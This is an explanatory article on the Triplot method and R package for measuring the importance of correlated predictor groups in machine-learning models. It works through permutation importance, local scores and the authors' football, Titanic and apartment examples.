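# Triplot: measuring variable importance when predictors are correlated

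## Why correlated predictors make importance scores misleading

Triplot is a method for finding out which predictors (input variables) a model relies on when those predictors are correlated, and a software package for the statistical programming language R. The usual tools score predictors one at a time and ignore the correlations between them, a weakness that Pękala, Woźnica and Biecek (2021) address in *Triplot*. When two predictors carry nearly the same information, these tools can assign all the importance to one of them, or give both scores that are too low or too high. Triplot scores single predictors and also groups of correlated ones, which Pękala and colleagues call aspects, and draws the scores beside a tree that shows how the groups formed.

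The software began as a function in an older R package, DALEXtra, and then became a separate package called aspectImportance. It was released as triplot on CRAN, the central repository of R packages, on 9 June 2020, and the paper followed in April 2021. CRAN (2025) archived the package on 7 November 2025 because issues remained uncorrected despite reminders.

### Permutation importance

Most of what follows rests on one simple procedure. Take a model f that is already trained, a table of data with n rows, and a loss L, a number for how far a prediction lies from the true value. Compute the average loss. Then shuffle the values of one predictor, Xj, across the rows, leave every other column alone, and compute the average loss again with the same model. The permutation importance of Xj is the increase:

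importance of Xj = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with Xj shuffled)) − (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

The shuffled column keeps the same values, so its average and spread don't change, but it no longer contains information about the outcome. If the loss hardly changes, the model's predictions did not depend much on that column. Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001 for random forests, which average many decision trees. The method is model-agnostic because it requires only a model's predictions, not knowledge of its internal structure.

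Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the measure so that a whole set of predictors can be shuffled together. Every column in the set follows the same reordering of rows, so the set's values from any one row stay together. Triplot uses this joint permutation to score groups of predictors across a dataset. Fisher and colleagues mostly use the ratio of the two losses, but they note that many of their results also apply to the difference.

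Permutation importance is a global measure, which means it describes the model over a whole dataset. A local measure describes a single prediction, such as the score a credit model gives one applicant. A predictor that matters globally may contribute nothing to that prediction. Triplot offers both kinds of measure, and its own local method resembles LIME.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction. LIME creates many altered versions of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to those outputs. The fit gives more weight to versions closer to the original, and the simple model's coefficients are the explanation.

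Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the predictors. Each predictor's share is the average change in the prediction when its value is added to those already known, taken over all possible orders of adding the predictors.

### Two models that predict almost equally well

Suppose the outcome follows the rule y = X1 + X2 + ε. Both predictors have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The noise ε is independent of them and has variance σ². Model A is the true rule, X1 + X2. Model B is 2·X1, which doesn't use X2.

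Model A's error is ε, so its mean squared error is σ². Model B's error is y − 2·X1 = X2 − X1 + ε. The variance of X2 − X1 is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1, so B's mean squared error is σ² + 0.1. The extra 0.1 is small compared with the variance of X1 + X2, which is 3.9. If the noise variance σ² is 1, a test set of a hundred rows could easily be too small to distinguish the two models.

In a large dataset, shuffling X1 replaces it with a value X1′ that behaves like a fresh draw, independent of everything else in its row. Model A's error becomes X1 − X1′ + ε, with variance 2 + σ². Subtracting the original σ² leaves an importance of 2, and by symmetry X2 also scores 2. Model B's error becomes X1 + X2 − 2·X1′ + ε, with variance 3.9 + 4 + σ². Subtracting the original σ² + 0.1 leaves an importance of 7.8 for X1. Shuffling X2 doesn't change model B's predictions, so X2 scores 0.

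Joint permutation draws X1′ and X2′ from the same row, so they keep their correlation of 0.95. Model A's error is then (X1 + X2) − (X1′ + X2′) + ε, which has variance 3.9 + 3.9 + σ², and the importance of the pair is 7.8. Model B doesn't use X2, so the pair's importance is also 7.8, the same value as before. The table adds a model halfway between the two.

| Model | Mean squared error | Importance of X1 | Importance of X2 | Importance of the pair |
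|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: X1 + X2 | σ² | 2 | 2 | 7.8 |
| 1.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | σ² + 0.025 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 7.8 |
| B: 2·X1 | σ² + 0.1 | 7.8 | 0 | 7.8 |

An analyst with model A would report that the two predictors matter equally, while one with model B would report that X2 is useless. Each would be right about their own model but could be badly wrong if they took the score as a fact about the outcome.

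Under squared error, the pair's score does not depend on how the model splits weight between X1 and X2. Fisher and colleagues show that when all of a linear model's predictors are shuffled together, their squared-error importance is twice the covariance between the outcome and the prediction. In the example, y covaries equally with X1 and X2, so the pair's score is the same for any two coefficients that add up to 2. Under root mean squared error, triplot's default, the scores differ slightly. With a noise variance of 1, the pair scores 1.97 in model A and 1.93 in model B, which is close enough for most purposes.

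Adding the single scores does not give the joint score. In model A, they sum to 4, about half the joint score of 7.8. When both predictors move to another row together, the two resulting errors tend to have the same sign. The square of their sum is then larger than the sum of their squares, and this extra cross term accounts for the remaining 3.8.

Fisher and colleagues say correlated or redundant predictors are a common reason why several good models can rely on different inputs. They propose reporting the highest and lowest importance a predictor has in any well-performing model. The spread can be wide in practice. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares permutation importance across two collections of near-optimal models for the same task. One predictor's scaled importance was near zero or near one in most models in the first collection, but clustered between 0.25 and 0.6 in the second, which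 mixed boosted trees, neural networks and other types. Correlation may not be the only cause of such disagreement, but models A and B show that it is enough on its own.

Better scoring of single predictors cannot remove the difficulty. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of collinear predictors can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. If retraining can yield one good model that relies on X1 and another that relies on X2, a fixed ranking that must put one above the other is wrong about one of the models. For gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees one after another, the predictor chosen first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of the other in their theory, where ρ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.95 that is a factor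 of about ten, although their experiments showed that the formula needed a correction. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores of many retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable predictors. A group score also gives up the order of predictors within the group, but it needs only one model. However, it can't show whether that model is more like A or more like B.

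### Rows that could not exist

Shuffling a correlated predictor causes trouble even when it is clear which model to explain, because it creates rows unlike those in the original data. In the example, X1 and X2 are almost always close together, and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.32. Shuffling X1 raises this to 1.41. If the predictors follow a normal distribution, the share of rows where they differ by more than 1 rises from less than 0.2 percent to 48 percent.

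Models A and B still work on such rows because their linear formulas are known and apply everywhere. A flexible model learned from data has to extrapolate to them, because its training rows lay in a narrow band where X1 and X2 have similar values. Permutation importance then largely measures how the model behaves on combinations of values that the training data hardly contain.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) argue in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* that shuffling a predictor that is correlated with others forces the model to extrapolate. In an earlier version of the work, *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) describe a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted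 Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

Odd rows would be harmless if models made sensible predictions for them. Hooker and Mentch tested the effect on importance scores with simulations in which they knew the correct ranking. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten predictors plus a little noise. The first five predictors had a weight of 1, and only the first two were correlated with each other. When that correlation was zero, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked the predictors correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked the first two above the other three with the same weight, and frequently above a predictor with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression still ranked them correctly. The distortion therefore requires both correlated predictors and a flexible model, which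 is a common combination. Larger samples removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how this happens. It trained a random forest on 200 points in which the outcome depended only on x1, while x2 was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Within the band where the data lay, the forest's predictions changed only with x1. In the empty corners outside the band, they also changed with x2. A decision tree divides the space into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each, so its predictions in an empty corner are based on points from one end of the band or the other. Shuffling x2 moves many rows into those corners, where the predictions change sharply, so x2 gets a positive importance score despite being irrelevant. Neural networks failed in a different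 way, with networks trained on fresh samples of the same kind disagreeing more with each other the farther they predicted from the data.

Hooker and Mentch's real-data example is harder to interpret. On hourly bicycle rentals, the standard random-forest score ranked temperature as important, but temperature's rank fell sharply when they shuffled it and then trained a new forest. Part of the drop may come from the removal of extrapolation, and part may come from the new forest using other predictors that track temperature, which is the same problem as with models A and B.

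One way to avoid impossible rows is to shuffle X1 only among rows with similar values of X2. This measures conditional importance, which is how much a predictor adds to the information in the other predictors. In model A, it cuts the scores of X1 and X2 from 2 each to 2 × (1 − 0.95²), or about 0.2, so both look negligible even though together they carry all the signal. Hooker and Mentch nevertheless recommend conditional shuffling or retraining over the ordinary procedure. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider the underestimate as concerning as the extrapolation. The choice seems to depend on the purpose, since a low conditional score is correct for deciding whether to stop collecting X1 but misleading about what drives the predictions.

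The same choice arises with Shapley values. The usual method fills in unknown predictors without regard to the known ones, which again produces unrealistic rows. The conditional version avoids those rows but can assign importance to a predictor that the model never uses. In model B, which does not contain X2, Zhu and Apley's formulas for the average squared Shapley value give 1.29 for X1 and 0.90 for X2.

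Joint permutation avoids part of this dilemma. It shuffles X1 and X2 together, so every shuffled row still holds a pair of values that occurred in the data. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know for correlated predictors is to remove or permute pairs of them jointly and then retrain the model. Triplot leaves out the retraining. If a group correlates with predictors outside it, permuting the group will still produce unrealistic rows, because the group's values may not fit the other values in the row. How well joint permutation avoids the problem therefore depends a good deal on which predictors the group includes.

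### Many measurements, one number

Pękala and colleagues give a second reason for scoring groups of predictors, which is that the explanation is easier to understand. A credit-scoring dataset from FICO records defaults over several time spans, and a sensor network may produce many readings each of temperature, humidity and air quality. A chart with a bar for every reading is hard to take in, and one importance score for temperature may be closer to what the reader wanted to know.

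Gouveia, Silva and Amancio (2026) faced this problem in *Auditing automated research assessment*, when they asked which official criteria actually separate the levels of a Brazilian research grant. They measured each indicator, such as publications or student supervision, over three time windows. Many standard selection methods would keep one window and drop the others more or less arbitrarily, which is little help in judging whether the criterion matters. Gouveia and colleagues instead shuffled blocks of related columns across researchers and tested whether each real block carried more signal than its shuffled copies.

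Predictors grouped for readability need not be correlated. The Titanic example in RDocumentation's entry for *aspect_importance*, the function from which triplot grew, groups ticket class and fare into an aspect named "wealth", and a passenger's sex and age into one named "personal". Class and fare would probably be grouped together under any sensible measure of correlation, but sex and age are together only because a person chose to group them.

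## How triplot groups predictors and scores the groups

Triplot first builds a tree of predictors from their correlations, then scores every group in the tree. The tree depends only on the data, so two models trained on the same data share it, but their scores can differ. The package calculates scores differently for a whole dataset than for a single prediction. The source code of version 1.3.0 (July 2020), the newest release in CRAN's *Index of /src/contrib/Archive/triplot*, differs from the paper in a few places that affect the scores.

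### The tree

Hierarchical clustering starts with each predictor in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one remains. Triplot measures the distance between two predictors as

distance = 1 − |r|

where r is Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks instead of raw values. It equals 1 or −1 whenever one predictor always rises or always falls with the other, even along a curve. Perfectly correlated predictors are therefore at distance 0 and uncorrelated ones at distance 1.

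Clustering also needs a rule for the distance between groups. Triplot's default is complete linkage, which uses the least similar pair. Suppose |r| is 0.9 for A and B, 0.7 for A and C, and 0.5 for B and C. A and B merge first, at 0.9. C then joins them at 0.5, the weaker of its two correlations. Under single linkage, which uses the most similar pair, C would join at 0.7. Complete linkage guarantees that the absolute correlation between every pair in a group is at least as high as the level at which the group formed.

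Predictors in different groups can still have a correlation above the cutoff. If an analyst cuts the tree at 0.6, the groups are {A, B} and {C}, even though A and C have a correlation of 0.7. Shuffling {A, B} then breaks the correlation between A and C and produces some of the unrealistic rows that grouping was meant to prevent.

The tree can also miss a dependence that involves three predictors. Let X1 and X2 be independent with equal spread, and let X3 be their sum. Any two determine the third, and X3 has a correlation of about 0.7 with each of the others. But X1 and X2 are uncorrelated, so the last of the three joins at a level of zero. The tree can similarly miss a U-shaped relation, because a predictor spread evenly around zero has no rank correlation with its own square.

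Because the distance is computed from correlations, the tree works only for numeric predictors, and the code stops with an error if any column is not numeric. An analyst could number the categories of a predictor such as port of embarkation, but the ports have no natural order, and a different numbering would give a different tree.

The absolute value in the formula discards the sign, so a correlation of −0.9 puts two predictors as close together as a correlation of 0.9. This is reasonable for deciding what to shuffle together, because shuffling either kind of pair separately produces rows with unlikely combinations of values. But a group may therefore contain predictors that move in opposite directions. The printed results for a single prediction can include each group's weakest correlation and a flag for groups that contain a negative correlation.

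### Global scores

Triplot takes its joint permutation from DALEX, an R package for explaining models, and the code is in *Feature Importance*. The function draws up to 1,000 rows and calculates the model's loss on them. For each group, it then shuffles the group's columns together and calculates the loss again. It does this ten times, with a fresh sample each time, and averages the results. According to its documentation, the dataset should be a validation set, meaning data not used to train the model.

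The default output is the loss after permutation, not the increase in loss, so it is easy to misread. R Documentation's *Dataset Level Variable Importance as Change in Loss Function after Variable Permutations* also lists the ratio of the new loss to the original one and the difference between them. A useless predictor scores 1 as a ratio and 0 as a difference, but its raw loss is the same as the full model's. In model B, where the noise variance is 1, the unused X2 scores 1.05. All three versions rank the groups of one model in the same order, but raw losses are a poor guide for comparing models because an inaccurate model gets high scores for everything.

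The last merge puts all predictors into one group. Shuffling them all together matches each outcome with the prediction for some other row, so the resulting loss is what the model would have if its predictions were unrelated to the outcomes. ModelOriented, the project through which the authors publish their software, calls this the baseline value. The code always calculates it as a raw loss, so if the user has asked for ratios or differences, the last score is on a different scale from the others.

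The code also calculates far more scores than it needs. After the first merge of p predictors there are p − 1 groups, after the second p − 2, and so on. At each merge the code scores all the current groups, then keeps only the score of the new one. It handles the last merge separately, and the other merges take p(p − 1)/2 − 1 group scores in total. With the 37 predictors in the main example of Pękala and colleagues, the code calculates 665 scores and keeps 35. With ten rounds of 1,000 rows, that is 6.65 million predictions where 350,000 would be enough. With 200 predictors, it would calculate 19,899 scores and keep 198. The extra predictions hardly matter for a linear model, but they could slow the calculation considerably for a large forest.

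### Scores for a single prediction

The function predict_aspects scores groups for one case, such as one apartment or one passenger. It takes these steps:

1. Draw N rows at random from the dataset, with replacement.
2. For each row, pick a group at random, twice. The two picks may fall on the same group, so each row ends up with one or two marked groups.
3. Overwrite the marked groups in each row with the values from the case to be explained.
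4. Calculate the model's prediction for each row before and after the change, and record the difference.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts this difference from the marks. The coefficients are the group scores.

Let X be the table of marks, with a row for each sampled row and a column for each group, holding 1 where the function overwrote the group and 0 elsewhere. Let Y be the list of differences. The paper gives the scores γ as the usual least-squares solution:

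γ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀY

Each diagonal entry of XᵀX is the number of rows in which the function overwrote a particular group, and each off-diagonal entry is the number of rows in which it overwrote both groups in a pair. Each entry of XᵀY is the sum of the changes in prediction over the rows where the function overwrote a particular group.

A group's score is roughly the average change in prediction when the case's values for that group replace those in ordinary rows. Pękala and colleagues point out that a case with average values will have scores near zero for every group. They also note that if a replacement raises the prediction in some rows and lowers it in others, the changes can cancel, so a group that the model uses heavily may appear to have no effect.

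The method is less local than LIME, which alters the case itself and gives more weight to versions close to the original. Predict_aspects starts from other rows, replaces one or two groups of values in each with the case's values, and weights all rows equally. With 37 groups, a typical altered row still has 35 groups of values that don't come from the case. If a model raises its prediction only when three groups all have unusual values, replacing two at a time will rarely trigger the effect. An alternative sampling option lets the user replace more groups per row.

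### What correlation does to the local scores

For a linear model, the expected score has a simple form. Write the model as f(x) = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ, the case as x\*, and a sampled row as a. Overwriting group G changes the prediction by

Σ βⱼ(x\*ⱼ − aⱼ), summed over the members j of G.

If the function overwrites two groups in the same row, their changes add up. It chooses the groups without looking at the row's values, so on average each aⱼ is simply the mean of that predictor. The expected score of G is therefore

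score of G = Σ βⱼ(x\*ⱼ − mean of xⱼ), summed over the members j of G.

This formula contains no correlation term, so a predictor's expected score is the same whether its correlation with its neighbour is 0 or 0.95. A group's score is the sum of its members' scores, whereas under joint permutation the pair in model A scored almost twice the sum of its members' scores. In a local triplot of a linear model, correlation therefore affects only which scores are added together. The same is true of any additive model, which sums a separate curve for each predictor.

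Adding the scores can still be useful. For a case with X1 = X2 = 1, each predictor scores 1 in model A, while X1 scores 2 and X2 scores 0 in model B, so the pair scores 2 in both models. The totals match only because the two values are equal. With X1 = 1 and X2 = 0.5, the pair scores 1.5 in model A and 2 in model B.

Grouping also reduces extrapolation in flexible models, as it does in joint permutation, because replacing X1 and X2 together gives the row two values from the same real case.

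### An intercept that the paper leaves out

The formula in the paper has no intercept, which is logical because a row with no replacements would show no change in prediction. The code still fits an intercept and then drops it from the results. For additive models, the expected intercept is zero, so this does not change the scores on average, but it makes them noisier.

This is because most rows have exactly two replacements. In those rows, raising every score by some amount and lowering the intercept by twice that amount doesn't change the fit. Only rows with a single replacement rule this out, and with 37 groups there are about 27 of them in every 1,000. The intercept is therefore imprecise, and any error in it shifts all the scores together. If the groups matter about equally, this roughly doubles the variance of each score.

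When predictors interact, the two versions can disagree even with unlimited data. Suppose the model is f = X1·X2, the predictors are uncorrelated with mean 0, and both equal 2 in the case to be explained. The prediction is 4 and the average prediction is 0. Replacing one predictor changes the prediction by 0 on average, and replacing both changes it by 4. The paper's formula gives each predictor a score of 1.6. With an intercept, each gets 4, so the scores add up to 8, twice the gap they should explain. Shapley values would give each predictor 2.

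### The lasso option and the default settings

With many groups, a user may want to see only the few that matter most. The predict_aspects function can replace ordinary least squares with the lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. As the penalty grows, more coefficients become exactly zero. The user sets a maximum number of nonzero scores, and the function uses the smallest penalty it tried that meets this limit.

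ModelOriented's *Data and logistic regression model for Titanic survival* applies both versions to a random forest's prediction for an eight-year-old boy travelling third class. Least squares gave 0.211 for age and sex, −0.072 for class and fare, −0.044 for the port of embarkation and 0.003 for family members aboard. With a limit of two groups, the lasso gave 0.232 for age and sex, −0.040 for class and fare, and zero for the other two. The score for age and sex rose even though the lasso penalty pulls scores toward zero. A fresh random sample may be part of the reason. Dropping the port's negative effect probably also pushed the remaining scores up, because a row in which the port kept its old value is more likely to have had another group replaced.

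Pekala and Biecek (2020), in *Explaining Correlated Features in Machine Learning Models*, the package manual, list the default settings:

| Setting | Default | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Spearman | Tree |
| Linkage | Complete | Tree |
| Rows sampled (N) | 1,000 | Global and local scores |
| Permutation rounds (B) | 10 | Global scores |
| Loss | Root mean squared error | Global scores |
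| Form of the score | Raw loss after permutation | Global scores |
| Groups replaced per row | One or two | Local scores |
| Limit on nonzero scores | None (least squares) | Local scores |

The default N drops to 100 if the user passes predict_aspects a bare model instead of one wrapped by DALEX. The manual warns that a small N may give unstable results. Random error shrinks with the square root of N, so halving the error takes four times as many rows. R-bloggers' *Explaining predictions with triplot, part 2* (2020), a tutorial on local triplots, sets N to 5,000 in the call that draws the plot.

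Like a global triplot, a local one rescores all the groups at every merge, but it uses a single regression to score them all from the same altered rows. With 37 predictors and the default N, it needs about 72,000 predictions, roughly a hundredth as many as a global triplot, so larger samples are practical.

### Reading the three panels

A triplot has one row for each predictor, and the rows line up across three panels. The left panel is a bar chart of the single scores. The right panel is the correlation tree, where each join is labelled with the correlation at which it happened. The middle panel has the same branches, but each join's horizontal position shows the score of the group formed there. Its branches double back when a larger group scores lower than a smaller one inside it.

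It seems best to read the plot starting with the tree on the right, because it shows which predictors were grouped together. The tree always ends with all predictors in one group, so many joins, especially late ones, combine predictors that are barely related. In ModelOriented's example, a linear model predicts apartment prices from surface area, number of rooms, floor and construction year. Surface and rooms are strongly correlated, so their joint score in the middle panel is meaningful. Construction year joins them next, although it is correlated with neither. The middle panel also shows a score for these three predictors, but they form a group only because the algorithm has to keep merging until one group remains.

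For a strongly correlated group, the next step is to compare its score with its members' bars. In a global triplot, small bars beside a large group score suggest that the members share information the model relies on. If the group scores little more than its best member, the others add little to what that member provides. A group can also score less than its members. Suppose the outcome is X1 − X2 plus noise, the model predicts X1 − X2, and the two predictors have a correlation of 0.95. Shuffling either predictor alone adds 2 to the mean squared error, but shuffling both adds only 0.2, because the model uses only the difference between them, which is small.

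Local triplots are read differently because their scores have signs and, in an additive model, a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. For one apartment in ModelOriented's example, adding the number of rooms to surface raised the group's score, and adding construction year lowered it. In a linear model, the drop can only mean that construction year had a negative score or that the sample was noisy. In a flexible model, a group score that differs from the sum of its members' scores may also point to an interaction. The last join in a local triplot has no score, and the package draws it at 105 percent of the largest score only to close the tree.

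Drawing a triplot today may require an older version of ggplot2, the R package that handles the plotting. When CRAN (2025) last checked triplot, the drawing function failed on most platforms because the way it sets labels caused an error in the current ggplot2. The calculations still ran on those platforms, where 74 tests passed and the only two failures came from attempts to draw the figure.

### Groups chosen by the user

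The tree is optional because `predict_aspects` accepts any list of groups. A helper function can produce such a list by cutting the tree at a chosen correlation. Groups written by hand may include categorical predictors, because overwriting a value does not require computing a correlation. The Titanic example can therefore group passenger class and fare as "wealth". In a linear model, a category's score is its coefficient minus the average coefficient over the sampled rows. The permutation function in DALEX also accepts handwritten groups with categorical predictors, so only the automatic tree and the three-panel plot require numeric data.

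Hand-made groups don't have the tree's guarantee about correlations and can easily separate closely related predictors. The R-bloggers tutorial groups its football data by the game's categories of skill ratings, such as attacking, movement and defending. A player's finishing belongs to attacking and his long shots to power, although Pękala and colleagues list the two among the highly correlated ratings. Replacing the values in one group but not the other can then create a player with a very high rating for finishing and a very low one for long shots.

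The scores are in whatever units the model's prediction function returns, so scores from different models may not be directly comparable. For the eight-year-old passenger, ModelOriented reports a score for wealth of −0.739 in a logistic regression and −0.072 in the random forest. The first is in log-odds, R's default output for a logistic regression, while the second is on the probability scale.

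## What the authors' examples show and how the package has been used

The main demonstration uses data on about 5,000 footballers from the video game FIFA 20. The 37 predictors are age, height, weight and 34 skill ratings. Pękala and colleagues train a random forest to predict each player's market value in millions of euros.

### Ball control, dribbling and tackling

*Explaining models with Triplot, part 1*, a September 2020 tutorial from ResponsibleML, gives these global scores for the forest. Each score is the root mean squared error after shuffling, in millions of euros.

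| Group | Single scores | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Ball control, dribbling | 2.9 and 2 | 3.75 |
| Ball control, dribbling, curve, crossing | 2.9, 2 and two low scores | 3.95 |
| Sliding tackle, standing tackle | 1.9 and 1.7 | 2.4 |

Ball control and dribbling have a correlation of 0.95, and the two tackling skills 0.97. Raw losses rank the groups within one model correctly, so the forest clearly relies more on the first pair. It is harder to tell how much each skill adds, because every score includes the error that the forest makes before any shuffling, and the tutorial doesn't report that error.

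The missing number is probably below 1.7, the lowest score in the table, because shuffling a predictor rarely improves predictions on training data. If it is 0.8, the tackling skills add 1.1 and 0.9 separately and 1.6 together, less than their sum. If it is 1.6, they add 0.3 and 0.1 separately and 0.8 together, twice their sum. ResponsibleML remarks that grouping raises the tackling score "only" to 2.4, but the effect could be small or large, depending on the missing number.

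Squaring the scores gives a firmer result for ball control and dribbling. The mean squared error is about 8.4 when only ball control is shuffled, 4 when only dribbling is shuffled, and 14.1 when both are. Whatever the forest's original error was, shuffling both skills adds more error than the two separate increases combined. Model A in the first section behaved the same way, so the forest probably uses both skills in the same direction.

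Smaller differences, such as the 0.2 that curve and crossing add, are less reliable. ResponsibleML shuffled each group only once, while the package's default is ten times. The paper gives the first pair a score of 3.83 instead of 3.75, apparently for the same forest. A few expensive players can also strongly affect the score. If the forest's prediction for one player is off by 50 million after shuffling, that error alone adds 50²/5,000 = 0.5 to the mean squared error.

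The tutorial also calculates these scores on the players it used to train the forest. Each tree in a random forest is typically trained on about 63 percent of the rows, so any given player was in the training sample of most trees. The forest's original error is therefore smaller than it would be for new players. The scores describe how the forest reproduces values it was trained on, and different skills may help it predict the values of new players.

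Positioning, finishing, volleys, penalties, long shots and shot power form a larger group. Their correlations with each other are all at least 0.67, but their joint score is only 3.2, less than that of ball control and dribbling. A chart of single scores could not have shown this, because single scores don't add up to a joint score. Reactions has the highest single score, and it forms a fairly important pair with composure.

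The goalkeeping skills score 3 as a group, and adding the kicking rating doesn't change the score. Some of this score may come from extrapolation. Pękala and colleagues list goalkeeping and short passing among the highly correlated ratings, so shuffling only the goalkeeping ratings can create a player with a goalkeeper's reflexes and a midfielder's passing.

### The most valuable player

The most valuable player in the dataset is worth 105.5 million euros, and the forest predicts 89.9 million. R-bloggers also trains a gradient boosting model with 250 trees, which predicts 102.1 million. Both local explanations use nine groups of variables based on the game's categories.

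Four groups raise the forest's prediction the most: movement, attacking, mentality and "skill", which includes dribbling and ball control. Defending lowers it slightly. The same four groups contribute most in the boosted model, but less evenly, with movement and skill contributing more than in the forest. That fits the boosted model's higher prediction, but part of the difference in contributions may be noise because each explanation used its own random sample.

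Pękala and colleagues turn to these scores after noting that the forest's prediction is too low. The scores can't explain the error, because predict_aspects only compares the model's predictions for different rows and never uses the player's true value. A more likely reason is that each tree predicts an average of training values, so the forest will underestimate the most valuable player's value unless every tree puts that player in a group of their own. Gradient boosting doesn't have this limit, because it adds up the corrections from many trees.

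The local triplot of the same forest shows that agility and balance, two predictors in the movement group, contribute little to this prediction. Most of the movement score must therefore come from acceleration, sprint speed or reactions. Reactions seems the best guess, since it is the most important single predictor globally.

The scores may also add up to much less than the gap between this prediction and an average one. A very high price probably requires many good ratings at once, and the function replaces only one or two of the nine groups in each row.

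### Titanic scores in different units

ModelOriented explains two models' predictions for the eight-year-old Titanic passenger from the previous section. The logistic regression gives him a survival probability of 0.18, and the random forest gives him 0.52.

| Group | Logistic regression (log-odds) | Random forest (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Class and fare | −0.74 | −0.07 |

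Age and sex matter more in the forest than in the logistic model when the log-odds are approximately converted to probabilities, although comparing the columns directly gives the opposite result. A probability of 0.18 is −1.51 in log-odds. Subtracting the 0.35 for age and sex leaves −1.86, which is a probability of 0.13. Age and sex therefore raise the logistic model's prediction by about 0.05, compared with 0.21 in the forest. Class and fare lower it by about 0.14, which is roughly twice their effect in the forest, whereas a direct comparison of the columns would make it ten times.

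The unit depends on one argument in the code. Here ModelOriented passes R's standard prediction function and gets log-odds. The example on the package's front page omits that argument and gives probabilities, with class and fare scoring −0.122 for a 13-year-old boy in third class.

Comparing two runs of the same model can also mislead. The lasso run described in the previous section drew a new random sample, so the change in the forest's scores reflects both the method and chance. Setting the same random seed before both runs would have isolated the effect of the method.

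### An apartment and unstable scores

ModelOriented's apartment example uses a linear model of price per square metre, which predicts 3,818 for one apartment. Surface area and number of rooms, which have a correlation of 0.92, receive a joint score of 305, compared with 18 for the floor and −17 for the construction year.

ModelOriented then draws a local triplot of the same apartment and comments that every predictor has a positive influence, which contradicts the negative score for construction year. The comment may be a mistake, or construction year may have had a positive score in the triplot's new sample, because scores this close to zero can change sign by chance. This would have been easy to check, since a linear model's exact expected scores can be calculated from its coefficients and the averages of its predictors.

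Pękala and colleagues acknowledge that predict_aspects is unstable when the number of sampled rows, N, is low, but they don't say how many rows are enough. As a remedy for future work, they propose averaging the results of several runs. They also propose basing the function on Shapley values or on Break Down, a method that inserts the case's values one after another and records how the prediction changes at each step.

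The first remedy amounts to using a larger N, because averaging ten runs of 1,000 rows should reduce random error about as much as one run of 10,000 rows. It would not help with predictions that depend on many groups at once, but Shapley values would, because they measure what a group adds at every stage between an ordinary row and the complete case.

These examples show that grouping can change which predictors look important, but they cannot show that group scores are more accurate than single scores. Nobody knows how much dribbling contributes to a footballer's price, so there is no correct value to compare with 3.75. Testing accuracy would require data where the answer is known, such as simulated data.

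### The Python version

In 2021, Mateusz Krzyziński and Artur Żółkowski added the method to dalex, the Python counterpart of DALEX, as the aspect module. The module changes several things that caused problems in the R examples.

| | R package | Python module |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors allowed in the tree | Numeric | Numeric and categorical |
| Default local method | Simplified LIME | Simplified LIME |
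| Shapley values for groups | No | Optional |
| Default N for local scores | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Default global loss | Root mean squared error | Depends on the type of model |
| Default global results | Raw loss | Raw loss and its change |

The last row solves the problem with the football scores by letting a user see the increase in loss without knowing the original error. For classifiers, the default loss is 1 − AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random negative case above a random positive one.

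To include categorical predictors in the tree, dalex uses a different measure of association for each kind of pair. For two numeric predictors it uses Spearman correlation, as in R. For two categorical predictors it uses Cramér's V, which runs from 0 when the predictors are unrelated to 1 when one determines the other. For a mixed pair it uses eta-squared, roughly the share of the variation in the numeric predictor's ranks that the categories account for.

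These measures are not fully comparable because eta-squared is a squared quantity, while the correlation and Cramér's V are not. When two variables share half their variation, a numeric pair has a correlation of about 0.7, but a mixed pair has an eta-squared of only 0.5. Mixed pairs may therefore join the tree later than equally close numeric pairs.

Users can replace all three measures with the predictive power score, which measures how well one variable predicts another. This score can detect some relations that a rank correlation misses, such as U-shaped ones. Users can also supply their own function.

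The module still computes local scores with the simplified LIME method by default, but users can request Shapley values for groups of variables instead. The function then adds the groups in 25 random orders and averages how much each one changes the prediction. For a footballer whose value depends on many skills at once, these scores would add up to the difference between the player's predicted value and the average prediction.

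### Maintenance and use

Development of the R package largely stopped soon after its release. The last version on CRAN, 1.3.0, came five weeks after the first. A development version, 1.3.1, existed by early 2021 but never reached CRAN.

CRAN's final checks of triplot found errors on nine of thirteen combinations of operating system and R version. CRAN set a deadline of 31 October 2025 for fixing them and archived the package a week later. This was not unusual. In *Changes on CRAN*, Hornik, Ligges and Zeileis (2025) count 594 packages archived in the last three months of 2025, when the repository had about 23,000 active packages. The removal reflects a lack of maintenance and has no bearing on whether the method works. Users who need only global group scores can still get them from DALEX.

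Few people seem to have used triplot. By March 2021, Pękala and colleagues had counted 3,548 downloads over nine months, or about 390 a month. The larger packages in their comparison, such as DALEX and iml, averaged between 2,600 and 3,700 a month. Later monthly counts are lower, at 111 in one software index and 268 in another. Even these may overstate its use, because download counts usually include automated copying and testing. Triplot's GitHub repository has nine stars, and a catalogue of R packages lists no other CRAN package that builds on it.

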